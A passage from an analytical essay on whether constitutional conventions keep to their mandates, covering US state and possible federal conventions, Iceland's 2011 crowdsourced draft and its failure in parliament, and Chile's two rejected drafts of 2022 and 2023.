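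Pozen treats it as an established principle across the states that the people may constrain a convention and may also excuse its breaches. This follows from the agency argument. Opponents can still use the limit to ask a court, before the vote, to keep an unauthorised proposal off the ballot, or to campaign against the proposal on the ground that the delegates had no right to make it. If both fail, the proposal usually stands.

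Ratification was an imprecise remedy in Tennessee because voters could not judge the rule on rental units by itself. The state requires a separate vote on each amendment, but the rule was one clause in a long new section on taxation. To reject the clause, voters also had to reject tax relief for the elderly and exemptions for household goods.

Delegates also have a practical reason for restraint, because voters often reject what conventions propose. Dinan (2025), in *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Constitutional Conventions*, finds little evidence in the 250 conventions that runaway bodies enacted measures the public neither expected nor supported. He attributes this to delegates knowing that their work will face a popular vote. Kogan (2010) notes that many of the constitutions voters rejected came from conventions with unlimited authority, so a narrow task may also improve a draft's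 chances of approval.

Dinan's conclusion is sound for the ordinary conventions of the last century, but it shows only that they rarely defied the public, and a convention can please the public while breaking its terms. It also fits poorly with the conventions of 1860–61 and 1902, when delegates avoided a popular vote because they feared the result. The main restraint is therefore the habit of submitting drafts to a vote, which recent practice has hardly tested. No legislature has persuaded voters to call a convention since 1976, and the last convention of any kind, in Louisiana in 1992, consisted entirely of legislators.

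### Could anyone limit a federal convention?

Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress can propose amendments by two-thirds votes in both houses, and it must call a convention to propose them if the legislatures of two thirds of the states, now 34, apply for one. Either way, three quarters of the states, now 38, must ratify any amendment. Congress has never called such a convention, as the National Constitution Center's *Article V Constitutional Conventions* explains. At the Philadelphia Convention, Madison asked how one would be formed, by what rule it would decide and what force its acts would have, but the delegates left all three questions unanswered.

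The main dispute is over whether the states can apply for a convention limited to one subject. Law & Liberty's *The Failure of the Constitutional Amendment Process to Protect Federalism* defines a runaway convention as one that departs from the subject the legislatures chose, and notes that the risk of one may deter them from applying. A legislature that wants a balanced budget may prefer no convention to one that could propose an amendment on marriage. The National Constitution Center's *The Convention Method for Proposing Amendments* argues that limited conventions are therefore essential to the system and that runaway ones are unconstitutional. However, Article V mentions a convention "for proposing Amendments" and no power to restrict its subject, so some scholars conclude that the states can ask only for a general convention.

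Natelson, the lawyer who defended the Philadelphia delegates, has the most detailed plan for controlling a convention. In Pozen's summary, the legislatures would choose the delegates, give them binding instructions and recall any who disobeyed, and each state would have one vote. The instructions would be imperative mandates of the kind Delaware gave in 1787. By July 2023, 22 states had adopted rules for choosing delegates, and 18 of them left the choice to the legislature or its leaders. Pozen objects that nothing in Article V requires the controls Natelson proposes and that his evidence comes mainly from meetings of states before the Constitution existed.

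Opponents of a convention doubt that any such control would hold. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Likely Could Not Control Constitutional Convention on Balanced Budget Amendment* warns that delegates could set their own agenda, as it says the 1787 delegates did. It adds that if each state had one vote, the 26 least populous, with less than 18 percent of the nation's people, could send an amendment for ratification. Most of the Philadelphia delegates had broader commissions than the paper's account of 1787 implies, but their change to the ratification rule is a worrying precedent.

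State case law gives less support for limiting a federal convention than advocates of a limit might hope. State courts enforce limits because voters have approved them, but Article V provides for no popular vote on the call. The limits would come only from legislatures, and state courts have been reluctant to treat legislative restrictions as binding. Pozen suggests that Congress could first hold an advisory referendum to clarify the mandate, and could send the convention's proposals to elected state conventions for ratification, as it did to repeal Prohibition. Without such steps, the real safeguard is that 38 states must ratify an amendment. Thirteen states could therefore block any amendment, whether or not it fell within the call, as long as everyone respected the ratification rule.

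Common Cause, a group that opposes a convention, counted 28 valid applications for a balanced budget amendment in 2023, six short of the 34 required. A separate campaign, Convention of States, had collected 19 for a convention to reduce federal power. The totals depend on whether Congress may combine applications that legislatures passed decades apart and in different words.

That second subject is so broad that it would be hard to say when a convention had exceeded it. At a simulated convention the campaign held in 2023, delegates approved a proposal to let a simple majority of state legislatures cancel any action of Congress, the president or a federal agency.

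## Did Iceland's crowdsourced draft keep to its mandate, and why is it not law?

American state courts usually let voters excuse a convention that broke its terms. Iceland's drafting body kept to its terms, but voter approval did not make its constitution law. A council of 25 citizens wrote the draft in 2011 using comments the public sent in online, which is why people call it crowdsourced. Two thirds of those who voted in a 2012 referendum supported it, but parliament let it lapse the following spring without a vote.

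Iceland adopted its constitution in 1944, when it became a republic, and the text was almost identical to Denmark's, according to Participedia. In October 2008 the country's three largest banks collapsed. Protesters banging pots and pans forced out the centre-right government a few months later. A centre-left coalition won the April 2009 election and took up constitutional reform.

### What parliament asked for

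The Althing, Iceland's parliament, passed the *Act on a Constitutional Assembly* in June 2010. The Act provided for a "consultative" assembly of 25 to 31 elected members to review the 1944 constitution. Article 3 listed eight subjects that the assembly had to address and allowed it to take up any others it chose. The Act put no limits on what the new text could say.

Parliament set stricter limits on who could take part and for how long. The president, ministers and members of parliament could not stand for election. Article 19 bound delegates "solely by their conviction", which ruled out imperative mandates. The assembly had two months, extendable by two more, and parliament's leadership wrote the assembly's rules of procedure.

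The Act dealt with the finished draft in one sentence of Article 27, which told the assembly to send its bill to the Althing "for process". Nothing obliged the Althing to vote on the bill, and the Act did not promise a referendum, although a referendum on the bill was among the matters the assembly had to discuss. The drafters had almost no upstream limits, but the downstream limit was very demanding. Under the 1944 constitution's amendment rule, which an ordinary act could not change, the Althing has to pass an amendment and dissolve, and the newly elected Althing has to pass the same text again.

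### From a random sample to an appointed council

On 6 November 2010 a National Forum of 950 people, drawn at random from the population register, spent a day discussing what the constitution should contain. A committee of seven experts summarised the results for the drafters in a 700-page collection of material that also included two complete draft constitutions.

Voters elected the 25-seat assembly on 27 November. Each of the 522 candidates was identified by a number, and voters could rank up to 25 of them. About 37 percent of the electorate took part, compared with an average of about 88 percent in parliamentary and presidential elections since 1946.

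The Act allowed any voter to challenge the election in the Supreme Court, and three people did. In January 2011 six judges declared the election invalid. Their objections included numbered ballot papers, which officials might have traced to individual voters, and cardboard partitions used instead of proper booths. They did not find that anyone had cheated or that the flaws had changed the result. Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the Independence Party, which had led the government during the crash, had appointed many of the judges.

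Rather than hold the election again, the Althing passed a resolution on 24 March 2011 that appointed the 25 winners to a Constitutional Council with the same eight subjects and the same freedom to add others. One winner declined, and the candidate in 26th place took the seat. The Council's rules of procedure directed its steering committee to follow the resolution. The members were nearly the same people, but they had a weaker claim to speak for the voters because the parliament whose powers they were to redesign had appointed them.

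The Council started work in April with a three-month deadline. It streamed its meetings and published successive drafts for comment. After a short extension, it approved a text of 114 articles at the end of July, with no votes against.

### The draft and the eight subjects

The draft dealt with every subject on the list.

| Subject in the Act | An example of what the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Foundations of the constitution | The Althing makes laws on behalf of the nation |
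| Legislature and executive | The Althing elects the prime minister, and ministers give up their seats |
| President | No more than three terms |
| Judiciary | The president or two thirds of the Althing must approve the appointment of judges |
| Elections and districts | Every vote counts equally, wherever the voter lives |
| Public participation | Ten percent of voters can force a referendum on a new law |
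| Sovereignty and foreign affairs | A treaty that transfers sovereign powers needs a binding referendum |
| Environment and natural resources | Resources in no private ownership belong to the nation permanently |

The draft also had substantial provisions on human rights and local government, which were not among the eight listed subjects. The version that went before parliament in 2013 had 25 articles on human rights and four on local government. Article 3 permitted additions, so these did not exceed the mandate.

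A critic could argue, as Lansing did at Philadelphia, that the Council drafted a replacement for a constitution that parliament had asked it to review, but the argument is weaker here. The Act required the assembly to prepare a bill for a constitutional act and let it take up any subject, so nothing in it implied that the old text had to survive. The Council also respected the ratification rule, which the Philadelphia delegates had not, by sending its bill to the Althing for a decision.

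The only real uncertainty in the mandate was what "consultative" meant. *Does Public Participation Really Matter?* (Hudson, 2017), a study based on the Council's records and interviews with some of its members, found that some expected parliament to approve the draft as a matter of course, while others expected it to make significant changes.

### What the public changed

Hudson, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, examined whether the online comments had altered the text. The Council had received 323 formal proposals, 311 of them substantive and from Icelanders. He used software to find every change of wording between one published draft and the next, then looked for proposals that had asked for the change before it was made. He found 29 matches, or 9.3 percent of the 311. The Council never adopted a proposal's exact wording.

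One early proposal asked for the protection of animals, and the Council added this after its tenth meeting. On 21 June 2011 another contributor wrote about the importance of access to information, citing a recent United Nations report that described internet access as a human right. The Council added a right to internet access three days later. Another comment asked for access to be uncensored, and the next draft made it "unrestricted".

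This method shows that a proposal came before a change but does not quite prove that it caused the change. Council members could have read the United Nations report themselves. Hudson asked several of them about his list, and none called any of the links spurious, though they could not recall every item and had an interest in appearing responsive. He also notes that his count excludes any influence on the agenda. The 2010 forum probably had such an influence, because the draft reflects most of its recommendations even though the Council had no duty to follow them.

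Proposals about rights were the most likely to succeed, by about 16 percentage points over those about political institutions, after allowing for how much discussion each proposal attracted. Hudson argues this is because drafters can add a right without disturbing the rest of the text, whereas a choice such as the number of electoral districts has winners and losers and requires changes elsewhere. Proposals from organised groups did no better than those from individuals.

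The contributors were few and not very representative. The 311 proposals came from 204 people, about three quarters of them men, and nine men wrote almost a quarter of the proposals. The number of proposals was still high for the size of the electorate, at about 130 per 100,000 voters, compared with 88 in Brazil's process in the 1980s and 67 in South Africa's in the 1990s.

*When public participation matters* instead compares the Council's text with the two expert drafts, and rates the Council's slightly better on some crucial points. That rating is a matter of judgement. The Council could consult the expert drafts, so it should have been able to improve on them even without the public's help. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of online comments from that of having doctors, a farmer and a pastor among the drafters.

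Crowdsourcing therefore added some rights and sharpened others, but it changed little in the provisions on institutions, which parliament would later fight about. Hudson's doctoral thesis, *The impact of public participation in constitution making*, argues that the public had so much influence in Iceland because no parties took part in the drafting. In South Africa, where strong parties negotiated the text, public submissions had a negligible effect. But the South African parties then voted for the constitution they had written, whereas no Icelandic party had a comparable stake in the Council's draft.

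### The referendum of 2012

The government wanted to hold a referendum alongside the presidential election of June 2012. The Independence and Progressive parties blocked this with a filibuster, so the vote took place by itself on 20 October. It was advisory, unlike the binding referendums that Chile later held on its drafts.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Should the Council's proposals be the basis of a bill for a new constitution? | 66.9% |
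| Should natural resources not in private ownership be national property? | 82.9% |
| Should the constitution have a provision on a national church? | 57.1% |
| Should voters be able to choose individual candidates more than they can now? | 78.4% |
| Should votes from all parts of the country have equal weight? | 66.5% |
| Should a certain share of voters be able to demand a referendum? | 73.3% |

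Voters disagreed with the Council on the church, which the Council had left to ordinary law. Although the church had been the most discussed topic online, the drafters had not learned from the comments what most voters wanted.

About 49 percent of the electorate voted, so only roughly one eligible voter in three said yes to the first question. Opponents emphasized the low turnout. Turnout in the two referendums on Iceland's debts to foreign depositors had been 62.7 percent in 2010 and 75.3 percent in 2011. Still, polls before the vote put support for the draft among all citizens at around 66 percent, so most of the people who stayed home were probably not against it. The parties that complained about low turnout had also blocked holding the vote on a date that would have raised it.

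On the first question, voters agreed only that the draft should be the *basis* of a bill, which left parliament free to revise it. Legal experts working for a parliamentary committee revised the draft before the bill reached the chamber that autumn. For example, the Council had written that nobody could be stripped of Icelandic citizenship, but the new version allowed it for people who held another citizenship, according to the notes to the bill published by Althingi.

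### How the bill died

The Althing debated the bill over the winter, and campaigners collected public statements of support from 32 of its 63 members, a bare majority. The speaker never put the bill to a vote. In the last weeks of the session, centre-left party leaders instead proposed a short bill on the procedure for future amendments. Margrét Tryggvadóttir, a member of a small party that had grown out of the protests, then moved to replace the articles of that bill with the entire new constitution. Her motion, *Breytingartillaga við frumvarp til stjórnarskipunarlaga*, has chapters on subjects ranging from human rights to local government. Parliament dissolved at the end of March 2013 without voting on the motion.

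The short bill did pass. Until April 2017 it allowed two thirds of the Althing to amend the constitution without an intervening election, if voters approved the change and the yes votes came to at least 40 percent of the electorate. The 2012 result would not have met that threshold. Nobody used the procedure before it expired.

### Testing the explanations

Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the Council, blames the self-interest of members of parliament. A vote in a rural constituency could count for nearly twice as much as one in the Reykjavík suburbs, and parties decided who stood high enough on their lists to win. The draft would have made all votes count equally and weakened the parties' control over who won seats, so members were judges in their own case, as Sieyès would have put it. Gylfason also points to the owners of fishing vessels, who stood to lose from national ownership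 of resources.

This is a plausible motive for many members, but it does not fully explain why the draft is not law. The Althing was free to remove the electoral articles and pass the rest, but it did not try. In 2016 and 2021, governments of different parties proposed narrower amendments that left the electoral system alone, and those failed too.

Another explanation is that the referendum had no legal force. Elster predicted in 2012 that parliament could hardly override a yes vote. He was literally right, because parliament never voted the draft down. But after a yes vote, letting time run out is much less embarrassing than voting no. Members who had said they supported the draft could go into the election without a recorded vote against it.

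A second advisory referendum, on 29 August 2026, helps to test this. Icelanders voted against restarting talks on joining the European Union, and the leaders of the governing parties immediately said they would respect the result, as Arnardóttir (2026) reported in *Ríkisstjórnin virði niðurstöðuna og taki málið af dagskrá*. Iceland Review's *What Happens Now After Iceland Rejects EU Talks?* (2026) notes that the vote did not change Icelandic law. Before the vote, Hjörtur Hjartarson wrote in Skessuhorn's *Virðir Alþingi úrslit þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslunnar 29. ágúst?* that the Althing had called five referendums on its own initiative and followed every result except that of 2012. An advisory vote can evidently bind in practice, but the no vote in 2026 only required the government to stop, which one cabinet can do quickly, while the yes vote in 2012 required two successive parliaments to act.

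The annulled election did some damage, though it is hard to say how much. Council members worried about their legitimacy, which is one reason they took the public's proposals so seriously. Critics still use the Council's origins against it. Guðmundsdóttir (2026), in *Stóra Stjórnarskrármálið*, complains that the task went mainly to celebrities and well-known activists while the country was in shock. Hjartarson, in Skessuhorn's *Landlægur misskilningur um þjóðaratkvæðagreiðslu*, notes that many Icelanders, including a leading poet, wrongly believe the court struck down the referendum rather than the election. If ratification cures earlier defects, as the American view holds, the 2012 referendum should have settled doubts about how the Council got its seats, but it did not persuade the draft's opponents to drop them.

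The text also drew serious criticism. In March 2013 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found the proposed institutions complicated and warned that they might cause political blockage and instability. These were reasons to amend the bill, which parliament had the power to do, but they came very late and gave hesitant members a respectable reason to delay.

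Party politics and the amendment rule together best explain why the draft is not law. The Progressive Party had demanded a constitutional assembly in 2009 but was opposing the draft by 2012. In a conference text, the Independence Party regretted how the government had handled constitutional change (Sjálfstæðisflokkurinn, 2013). The two parties won 38 of the 63 seats in the April 2013 election. Even if the outgoing Althing had passed the bill in March, the new one would have had to pass it again, and it almost certainly would not have. The centre-left needed to finish while the crisis still discredited its rivals, but the referendum came almost four years after the first protests, when the economy was already recovering.

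### Reform since 2013

The new prime minister appointed a committee from all the parties in parliament in November 2013, but none of its proposals became law. A further review between 2018 and 2021 produced agreement that every constitutional amendment should go to a referendum, according to an Icelandic government summary, but this too remains a proposal. Public support for the Council's draft outlasted the politicians' interest in it, and a January 2017 poll found 58 percent in favour.

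The present coalition, which took office in December 2024, has adopted two items from the old agenda. The Government of Iceland's *Platform for the Coalition Government* (2024) promises a constitutional clause on nationally owned resources and more equal votes through ordinary election law. The prime minister's section of the Government of Iceland's *Þingmálaskrá 157. löggjafarþings 2025–2026* (2025), the list of bills planned for that session, contained no constitutional amendment. The Althing's foreign affairs committee asked the University of Iceland's law institute whether joining the European Union would require one, and the institute replied in Lagastofnun Háskóla Íslands' *Álitsgerð um nauðsyn stjórnarskrárbreytinga* (2026). The August referendum has since removed EU membership as a reason to hurry.

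Equal voting has made more progress. Iceland Review's *Election Reform Would Create 27 Adjustment Seats* (2026) describes a working group's plan, sent to the Althing in September, to reduce the fixed seats in each of the six constituencies to six. The other 27 of the 63 seats would be adjustment seats, used to even out the results. Six is the fewest fixed seats the 1944 constitution allows, so the plan goes about as far towards the Council's proposal as parliament can without amending the constitution.

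## What did Chile's two constitutional bodies do with their limits?

Chile held binding referendums on its two drafts, in September 2022 and December 2023, whereas Iceland's parliament could ignore the referendum it had called. Chilean voters rejected both drafts. A left-leaning Constitutional Convention wrote the 2022 draft under a few limits on content, which nobody could enforce. A Constitutional Council with a right-wing majority completed the 2023 draft under twelve principles, and a panel of jurists could rule out any article that broke them. Both drafts were meant to replace the same constitution, so the two cases come closer than most to a fair test of what stricter limits achieve.

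Chile's constitution dates from 1980, under Augusto Pinochet's military regime. Chileans had amended it almost 70 times since 1989, and in 2005 Congress abolished the appointed and lifetime senators and removed Pinochet's signature, but people still objected to its origin. After mass protests in October 2019, most parties agreed on 15 November to let voters decide whether to replace it. In October 2020, about 78 percent voted to replace it. In May 2021, voters elected a Convention of 155 members, with 17 seats reserved for Indigenous peoples.

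### A blank page with four limits

The parties promised the Convention a "blank page". *¿Cuán autónoma fue la Convención Constitucional?* (Fuenzalida and Sierra, 2022) explains that under this rule, if the delegates could not agree on a subject, the new constitution would leave it out and the old article on it would not survive.

The other main rule required two thirds of the members, or 104 votes, for every article. A high threshold normally protects the existing text, because a minority that blocks a change keeps the old rule. But the Convention started from a blank page, so 52 members could block a new article without preserving the old one. Had they blocked every proposal on the central bank, for instance, the bank would have lost its constitutional protection and Congress could have changed its status by law. This gave both sides a reason to bargain, as long as each had 52 votes. Vamos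 por Chile, the coalition of the right, won 37 seats, too few to block an article alone.

Congress wrote the limits on content into Article 135 of the old constitution. The draft had to respect Chile's character as a republic, its democratic regime, final court judgments and the treaties in force. The article also barred the Convention's delegates from taking over the functions of other institutions, denying the old constitution's authority while it remained in force, or claiming to exercise sovereignty. Another article barred them from altering their own voting thresholds. Together, these rules prohibited almost everything Venezuela's assembly did in 1999.

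Under Article 136, five Supreme Court judges, drawn by lot for each case, would hear complaints that the Convention had broken its procedural rules. A quarter of the members had to sign a complaint, file it within five days, and show an essential flaw that had caused harm. The judges could only annul the act, and they could not consider the content of draft articles or the four limits in Article 135. No other court or authority could hear a complaint about the Convention's work.

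Fuenzalida and Sierra, two lawyers at the Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a think tank in Santiago, conclude that the content limits had no enforcement mechanism and were only statements of aim. The referendum could not enforce them either, because voters were deciding whether they wanted the new constitution, which is a different question from whether it respected Chile's treaties.

Nobody used the procedural route either. It required the support of a quarter of the Convention, or 39 members, and Vamos por Chile, whose delegates had the most reason to use it, had only 37. Fuenzalida and Sierra think the threshold was too high for such a fragmented body. Private citizens and a few delegates instead brought actions in the ordinary courts to protect fundamental rights. They challenged the handling of the two-thirds rule, the rules on public participation, a limit on debate and the Covid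 tests required at the door. Every action failed because the courts held that Article 136, which created the special procedure, left them no jurisdiction.

### A claim to original power

The Convention's rules of procedure described it as an assembly called by the people of Chile to exercise original constituent power. Venezuela's Supreme Court had struck the word "original" from a ballot question in 1999. But under the same article of the Chilean rules, the Convention's task was to write a proposal, and voters would decide on it.

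The bulletin *Tres puntos de desobediencia constitucional* (Monitor Constitucional CEP, September 2021) raised the worry that the Convention's claim might lead to an attempt to change the constitution in force. No such attempt followed. Congress, the president and the courts kept working throughout, and the delegates finished on 4 July 2022, exactly a year after they first met. The claim appeared to conflict with Article 135, which barred the Convention from attributing sovereignty to itself. But the delegates had placed sovereignty in "the peoples" of Chile and did not use the claim to take any powers, so if they breached the article, they did so only in their wording.

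Chile's other institutions also had more power over the Convention than Venezuela's had over its assembly. Congress continued to amend the old constitution while the delegates wrote a new one, and it controlled the Convention's funding. When the Convention's leaders asked in 2021 for an increase worth 69 percent of their budget, the government's budget office allowed 43 percent, though it later added more. The unit that administered the funds complained that the leaders had claimed to be short of money when they had spent only a quarter of their budget. Congress required monthly accounts for 2022.

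### Where the Convention broke its rules

The Convention departed most clearly from its limits in its rules on delegates' own seats. Under the old constitution, a delegate could resign only because of a serious illness confirmed by the Constitutional Tribunal. The Convention let its own members decide instead, by majority vote. The old constitution also provided no replacement for delegates elected as independents outside the party lists. The Convention's rules gave such a seat to the next candidate of the same gender on the same list of independents.

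The question of whether members could resign became urgent in September 2021, when Rodrigo Rojas Vade, one of the Convention's vice-presidents, admitted that he had lied about having cancer, the illness on which he had built his public image. He stopped attending but remained a member, and the state had to go on paying him. The Convention had its own rule for such cases, which conflicted with the constitution, but it did not apply the rule and waited for Congress to act. In March 2022 Congress amended the constitution to allow resignation for grave reasons, subject to approval by the electoral court. Rojas Vade resigned the day the reform was published, and the court accepted his resignation five days later.

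The dispute over voting was potentially more serious. The old constitution required a two-thirds majority to approve the draft articles and to adopt the rules for voting on them. In September 2021 the Convention let 30 delegates request a two-thirds vote on a particular rule, but an ordinary majority then decided whether to grant it. Vamos por Chile requested two-thirds votes on 30 rules and lost every time. An ordinary majority was therefore setting the voting rules, which the old constitution did not allow. Some delegates also wanted to lower the most important threshold, the one for the constitution's articles, to three fifths, but they failed.

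The Convention also planned to let voters settle some disputes before the final referendum. If an article won three fifths but not two thirds on its second vote, a majority could send it to a tie-breaking referendum. The old constitution did not allow these referendums, and the Convention, which could only ask other institutions to change the law, never held one.

Monitor Constitucional CEP called these three points disobedience but acknowledged that the Convention had otherwise followed its rules. That seems fair, though the breaches had little effect on the text. One concerned vacancies, another depended on outside help that never came, and the third, a vote on voting rules, left the two-thirds threshold for articles in place.

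No institution had the power to rule on whether the draft broke any of the four content limits. Constitute's *Chile 2022* (2022), an English translation of the draft, opens by describing Chile as a social and democratic state and a "solidary republic", which satisfies the first two limits on their face. The draft did not set out to overturn court judgments. A conflict with a treaty is harder to rule out, since a foreign investor, for example, might have objected to a particular change in property or resource rights. The most disputed word in the opening article was "plurinational", meaning that Chile contains several nations, and Article 135 did not forbid it.

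On 4 September 2022 voters rejected the draft by 62 percent to 38, with a turnout of 85.8 percent.

### Twelve bases

The parties read the result as a rejection of this draft and perhaps of how the Convention had worked. On 12 December 2022 nearly all of them signed the Agreement for Chile. Congress turned it into law the next month through Congreso Nacional's *Proyecto de reforma constitucional* (2023), which added Articles 144 to 161 to the old constitution. Article 154 listed twelve "institutional and fundamental bases" that any new text had to respect.

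| Base | What the new constitution had to contain or respect |
|---|---|
| 1 | A democratic republic whose sovereignty lies with the people |
| 2 | A unitary and decentralised state |
| 3 | Human dignity and the human rights in ratified treaties as limits on sovereignty; terrorism as contrary to human rights |
| 4 | Indigenous peoples as part of one indivisible Chilean nation, with respect for their rights and cultures |
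| 5 | A social and democratic state that develops social rights with fiscal responsibility, through state and private institutions |
| 6 | The flag, coat of arms and national anthem |
| 7 | Separate powers: an executive with sole initiative on spending bills, a unified judiciary, and a Senate and Chamber of Deputies |
| 8 | An autonomous central bank, electoral courts, public prosecutor and comptroller |
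| 9 | Rights including life, property, equality before the law, conscience and worship, and the family's preferential right to choose a child's education |
| 10 | Armed forces and police under civilian authority, with the two existing police forces named |
| 11 | At least four kinds of emergency powers |
| 12 | Care for nature and biodiversity |

Several of these bases would have ruled out parts of the 2022 draft, which called Chile plurinational, replaced the Senate with a chamber of regions and recognised Indigenous justice systems beside the national courts. Bases 4 and 7 excluded all three. The Venice Commission reviewed the new process at the Chilean Senate's request. Its *Opinión sobre la reforma constitucional de 2023* (2023) observed that the rules contrasted with the earlier ones or reacted against them, and found that the process met democratic standards.

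Voters never approved the twelve bases. TRICEL's *Memoria 2023* (2024), the electoral court's annual report, records two votes in 2023 connected with the new constitution, the election of the Council and the referendum on its text. Voters had called for the Convention of 2021 in a referendum, when the four limits of Article 135 were already in the constitution. American state courts treat a convention as bound by limits that voters have approved. By that reasoning, the twelve bases had a weaker claim to bind than the four limits. But the bases were part of the constitution in force, most parties had agreed to them, and there was somebody to apply them.

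### Three bodies and a narrow majority

Three bodies shared the work. An Expert Commission of 24, half chosen by each house of Congress in proportion to party strength, wrote a first draft between March and the end of May 2023, with three fifths needed to approve each article. The elected Constitutional Council then had four months to approve, amend or add to the draft, also by three fifths. A Technical Committee on Admissibility, made up of 14 jurists whom the Senate elected from a single list proposed by the Chamber of Deputies, could declare an approved article inadmissible if it contradicted one of the bases. Its members were to check articles during drafting, whereas a certifying court rules on a finished text. Article 4 of the *Reglamento Proceso Constitucional* (2023), the rules of procedure, also required the drafters to respect the bases.

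In November 2022, while the parties were still negotiating, Fuenzalida and Sierra warned that a committee of this kind might move political decisions to unelected experts, especially if it could screen proposed articles. The risk was real in principle, because jurists can interpret phrases such as "fiscal responsibility" and "unitary and decentralised" in many ways. The parties accepted it because they were more worried about another Convention.

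The Republican Party unexpectedly won the most seats in the election of 7 May 2023, taking 22 of 51. It stands to the right of Chile's traditional conservatives and had refused to sign the Agreement for Chile. Chile Vamos, the traditional right, won 11 seats, the parties of the left and centre-left won 17, and an Indigenous candidate won the remaining seat. The Convention had reserved 17 seats for Indigenous members, but Indigenous candidates now had to earn seats by their share of the national vote, and 3.13 percent earned them one.

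An article needed 31 votes in the 2023 Council, so the right's 33 seats were enough if its parties voted together, as García-Huidobro, Pacareu and Lang (2023) pointed out that August in *Los Acuerdos de la Derecha*. The left and the Indigenous member had 18 votes together and needed 21 to block an article. In the Convention, the right had needed 52 votes to block and had only 37. The parties had designed both thresholds to force a bargain, but in both elections one side won too few seats to demand one. If the 2023 rules had kept the Convention's two-thirds threshold, an article would have needed 34 votes, and the right would have been one short.

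Chuaqui et al. (2023) note that the Republicans lacked this weight in the other two bodies, whose membership reflected the Congress elected in 2021. So the experts, unlike the Council, had to compromise. Councillors proposed 1,092 amendments to the expert draft, including 400 from the Republicans. García-Huidobro and colleagues found at least 58 explicit or tacit agreements between right-wing parties on what to change. Some of these agreements reopened questions on which the right's experts had lost votes a few months earlier.

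### What the limits stopped

Fourteen councillors from the minority took the majority to the Supreme Court in August 2023. The new rules had lowered the signatures needed for a complaint from a quarter of the members to a fifth, so 11 were enough. The councillors argued that only the experts could decide the structure of the text, and that amendments adding whole chapters deprived other members of the chance to shape them. The judges rejected the complaint on 14 August. They reasoned that the rules barred amendments that replaced an entire chapter, which was different from adding one. They also saw no harm, because the amendments were only proposals that the Council would still debate. The Venice Commission records this as the only complaint to reach the court.

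The bases had some influence on what the majority tried to do, though it is hard to isolate. At the end of August, as voting on the amendments began, the Republicans withdrew several of their most contentious amendments, according to Diario Constitucional's *Boletín Semanal Proceso Constituyente 2023* (2023). One would have ranked human rights treaties below the constitution, which fitted badly with base 3. Others concerned the unborn child's right to life and a two-thirds rule for future constitutional amendments. Base 9 protects life without saying when it begins, and no base deals with the amendment rule, so the Republicans probably dropped those two for political reasons, as they needed at least nine votes from Chile Vamos.

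The majority came close to a limit in the treaty article. The experts had written that judges should interpret Chilean law compatibly with human rights treaties and in the way that best protects the individual. The Council instead required the law to be compatible with the constitution, with attention to the treaties, and told judges to distinguish treaties from non-binding international documents. The Venice Commission judged that the new wording still met international standards, but added that it had to be read in line with base 3. Here the base guided later interpretation of the text more than it restricted the drafting.

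Most of the bases did not constrain this majority. Conservatives already wanted the Senate, a single judiciary, named police forces and the family's choice of school, and would have written them without a mandate. The bases that might have constrained them were the ones the left had reason to want, such as the social state and the treaties. The parties had drawn up their list with the Convention in mind, but voters then elected a body with the opposite political leaning. The twelve bases were therefore much less effective than their number suggests, in the earlier sense that a mandate must change what delegates would otherwise have written.

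The bases also set minimum requirements but did not stop the Council from adding policies that a law could have dealt with, and it added many. When the experts proposed 210 changes to the Council's text in October, the Council accepted 152. It could accept a change by three fifths or reject it by two thirds, and 32 proposals won neither majority. That was to be expected, because the right had 33 of the 51 votes, one short of two thirds.

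Those 32 went to a joint commission of six councillors and six experts, where the right had seven seats and seven votes were enough to approve a proposal. Diario Constitucional reported in its mid-October bulletin that several of the disputed points passed by seven to five. They included a property tax exemption for people's main homes and a rule that the law must provide for the quickest possible expulsion of foreigners who had entered the country illegally. The commission agreed unanimously that expulsions had to respect human dignity and Chile's international obligations. On 30 October the Council approved the complete text by 33 votes to 17.

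The Venice Commission had warned against this three weeks earlier. It said that a constitution should not be a political programme for the majority of the day, and that "maximalist" texts full of specific social and economic policies were less likely to last. Most of the people it met in Santiago spoke favourably of the experts' draft. But the experts had no veto over the Council, and their version never went to the voters.

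### Two defeats

On 17 December 2023 about 56 percent of voters rejected the Council's draft.

| | Convention, 2021–22 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum before it was called | Yes, 78% in favour | No |
| Limits on content | Four | Twelve bases |
| Who could enforce them | Nobody | 14 jurists |
| Votes needed for an article | 104 of 155 | 31 of 51 |
| Weaker side | Right: 37 seats, 52 needed to block | Left and Indigenous member: 18 seats, 21 needed to block |
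| Complaints to the Supreme Court | None | One, rejected |
| Vote against the draft | 62% | 56% |

The Convention's conduct is one explanation for the 2022 result. The Rojas Vade affair, the quarrels over voting and the talk of original power all damaged its standing, and polls already showed falling trust in it by September 2021. This probably lost the draft some votes. But the 2023 process was orderly and supervised at every stage, and its draft also lost, so good conduct was evidently not enough to win approval.

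Another explanation is that different people voted. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected the Convention, and little more than 40 percent took part. It was compulsory in the 2022 referendum, so millions of people voted who had not helped choose the delegates. That helps explain why the Convention that wrote the draft was so far to the left of the country. Turnout rules do not explain the 2023 result, because voting was compulsory both for electing the Council and for judging its text. Voters gave right-wing parties a majority in May and rejected a right-wing constitution in December.

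Opposition to the government cannot by itself explain why voters rejected both drafts. President Gabriel Boric's side supported the 2022 draft, but his party opposed the 2023 draft.

The content of the drafts best explains both results. Wikiwand's *2023 Chilean constitutional referendum* reports complaints that the 2022 text was too long, too left-wing and too radical. The left made the opposite complaint about the 2023 text. Fernando Viveros, one of the councillors who had gone to court, said it turned health, education and justice into commodities. Each time, one side had enough votes to write the constitution without the other, but then needed a majority of the country's voters, which neither side reliably had. Voters had to accept or reject the whole text, so every partisan article gave some of them a reason to vote no.

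Another reason the drafts failed is that rejecting them left the 1980 constitution in force. The blank page had kept the Convention from using that text as a fallback, but voters could still choose it, and it had become easier to accept. Less than two weeks before the 2022 referendum, Congress lowered the majority needed to amend it to four sevenths, and many opponents of the draft campaigned on a promise to reject it and then reform. By December 2023, Chileans were voting on the constitution or its drafters for the fifth time in just over three years, and some may just have wanted the process to end, though the results cannot show how many. The conflict that had made replacement urgent in 2019 had eased, and delegates on either side had little to offer voters who found the old constitution tolerable.

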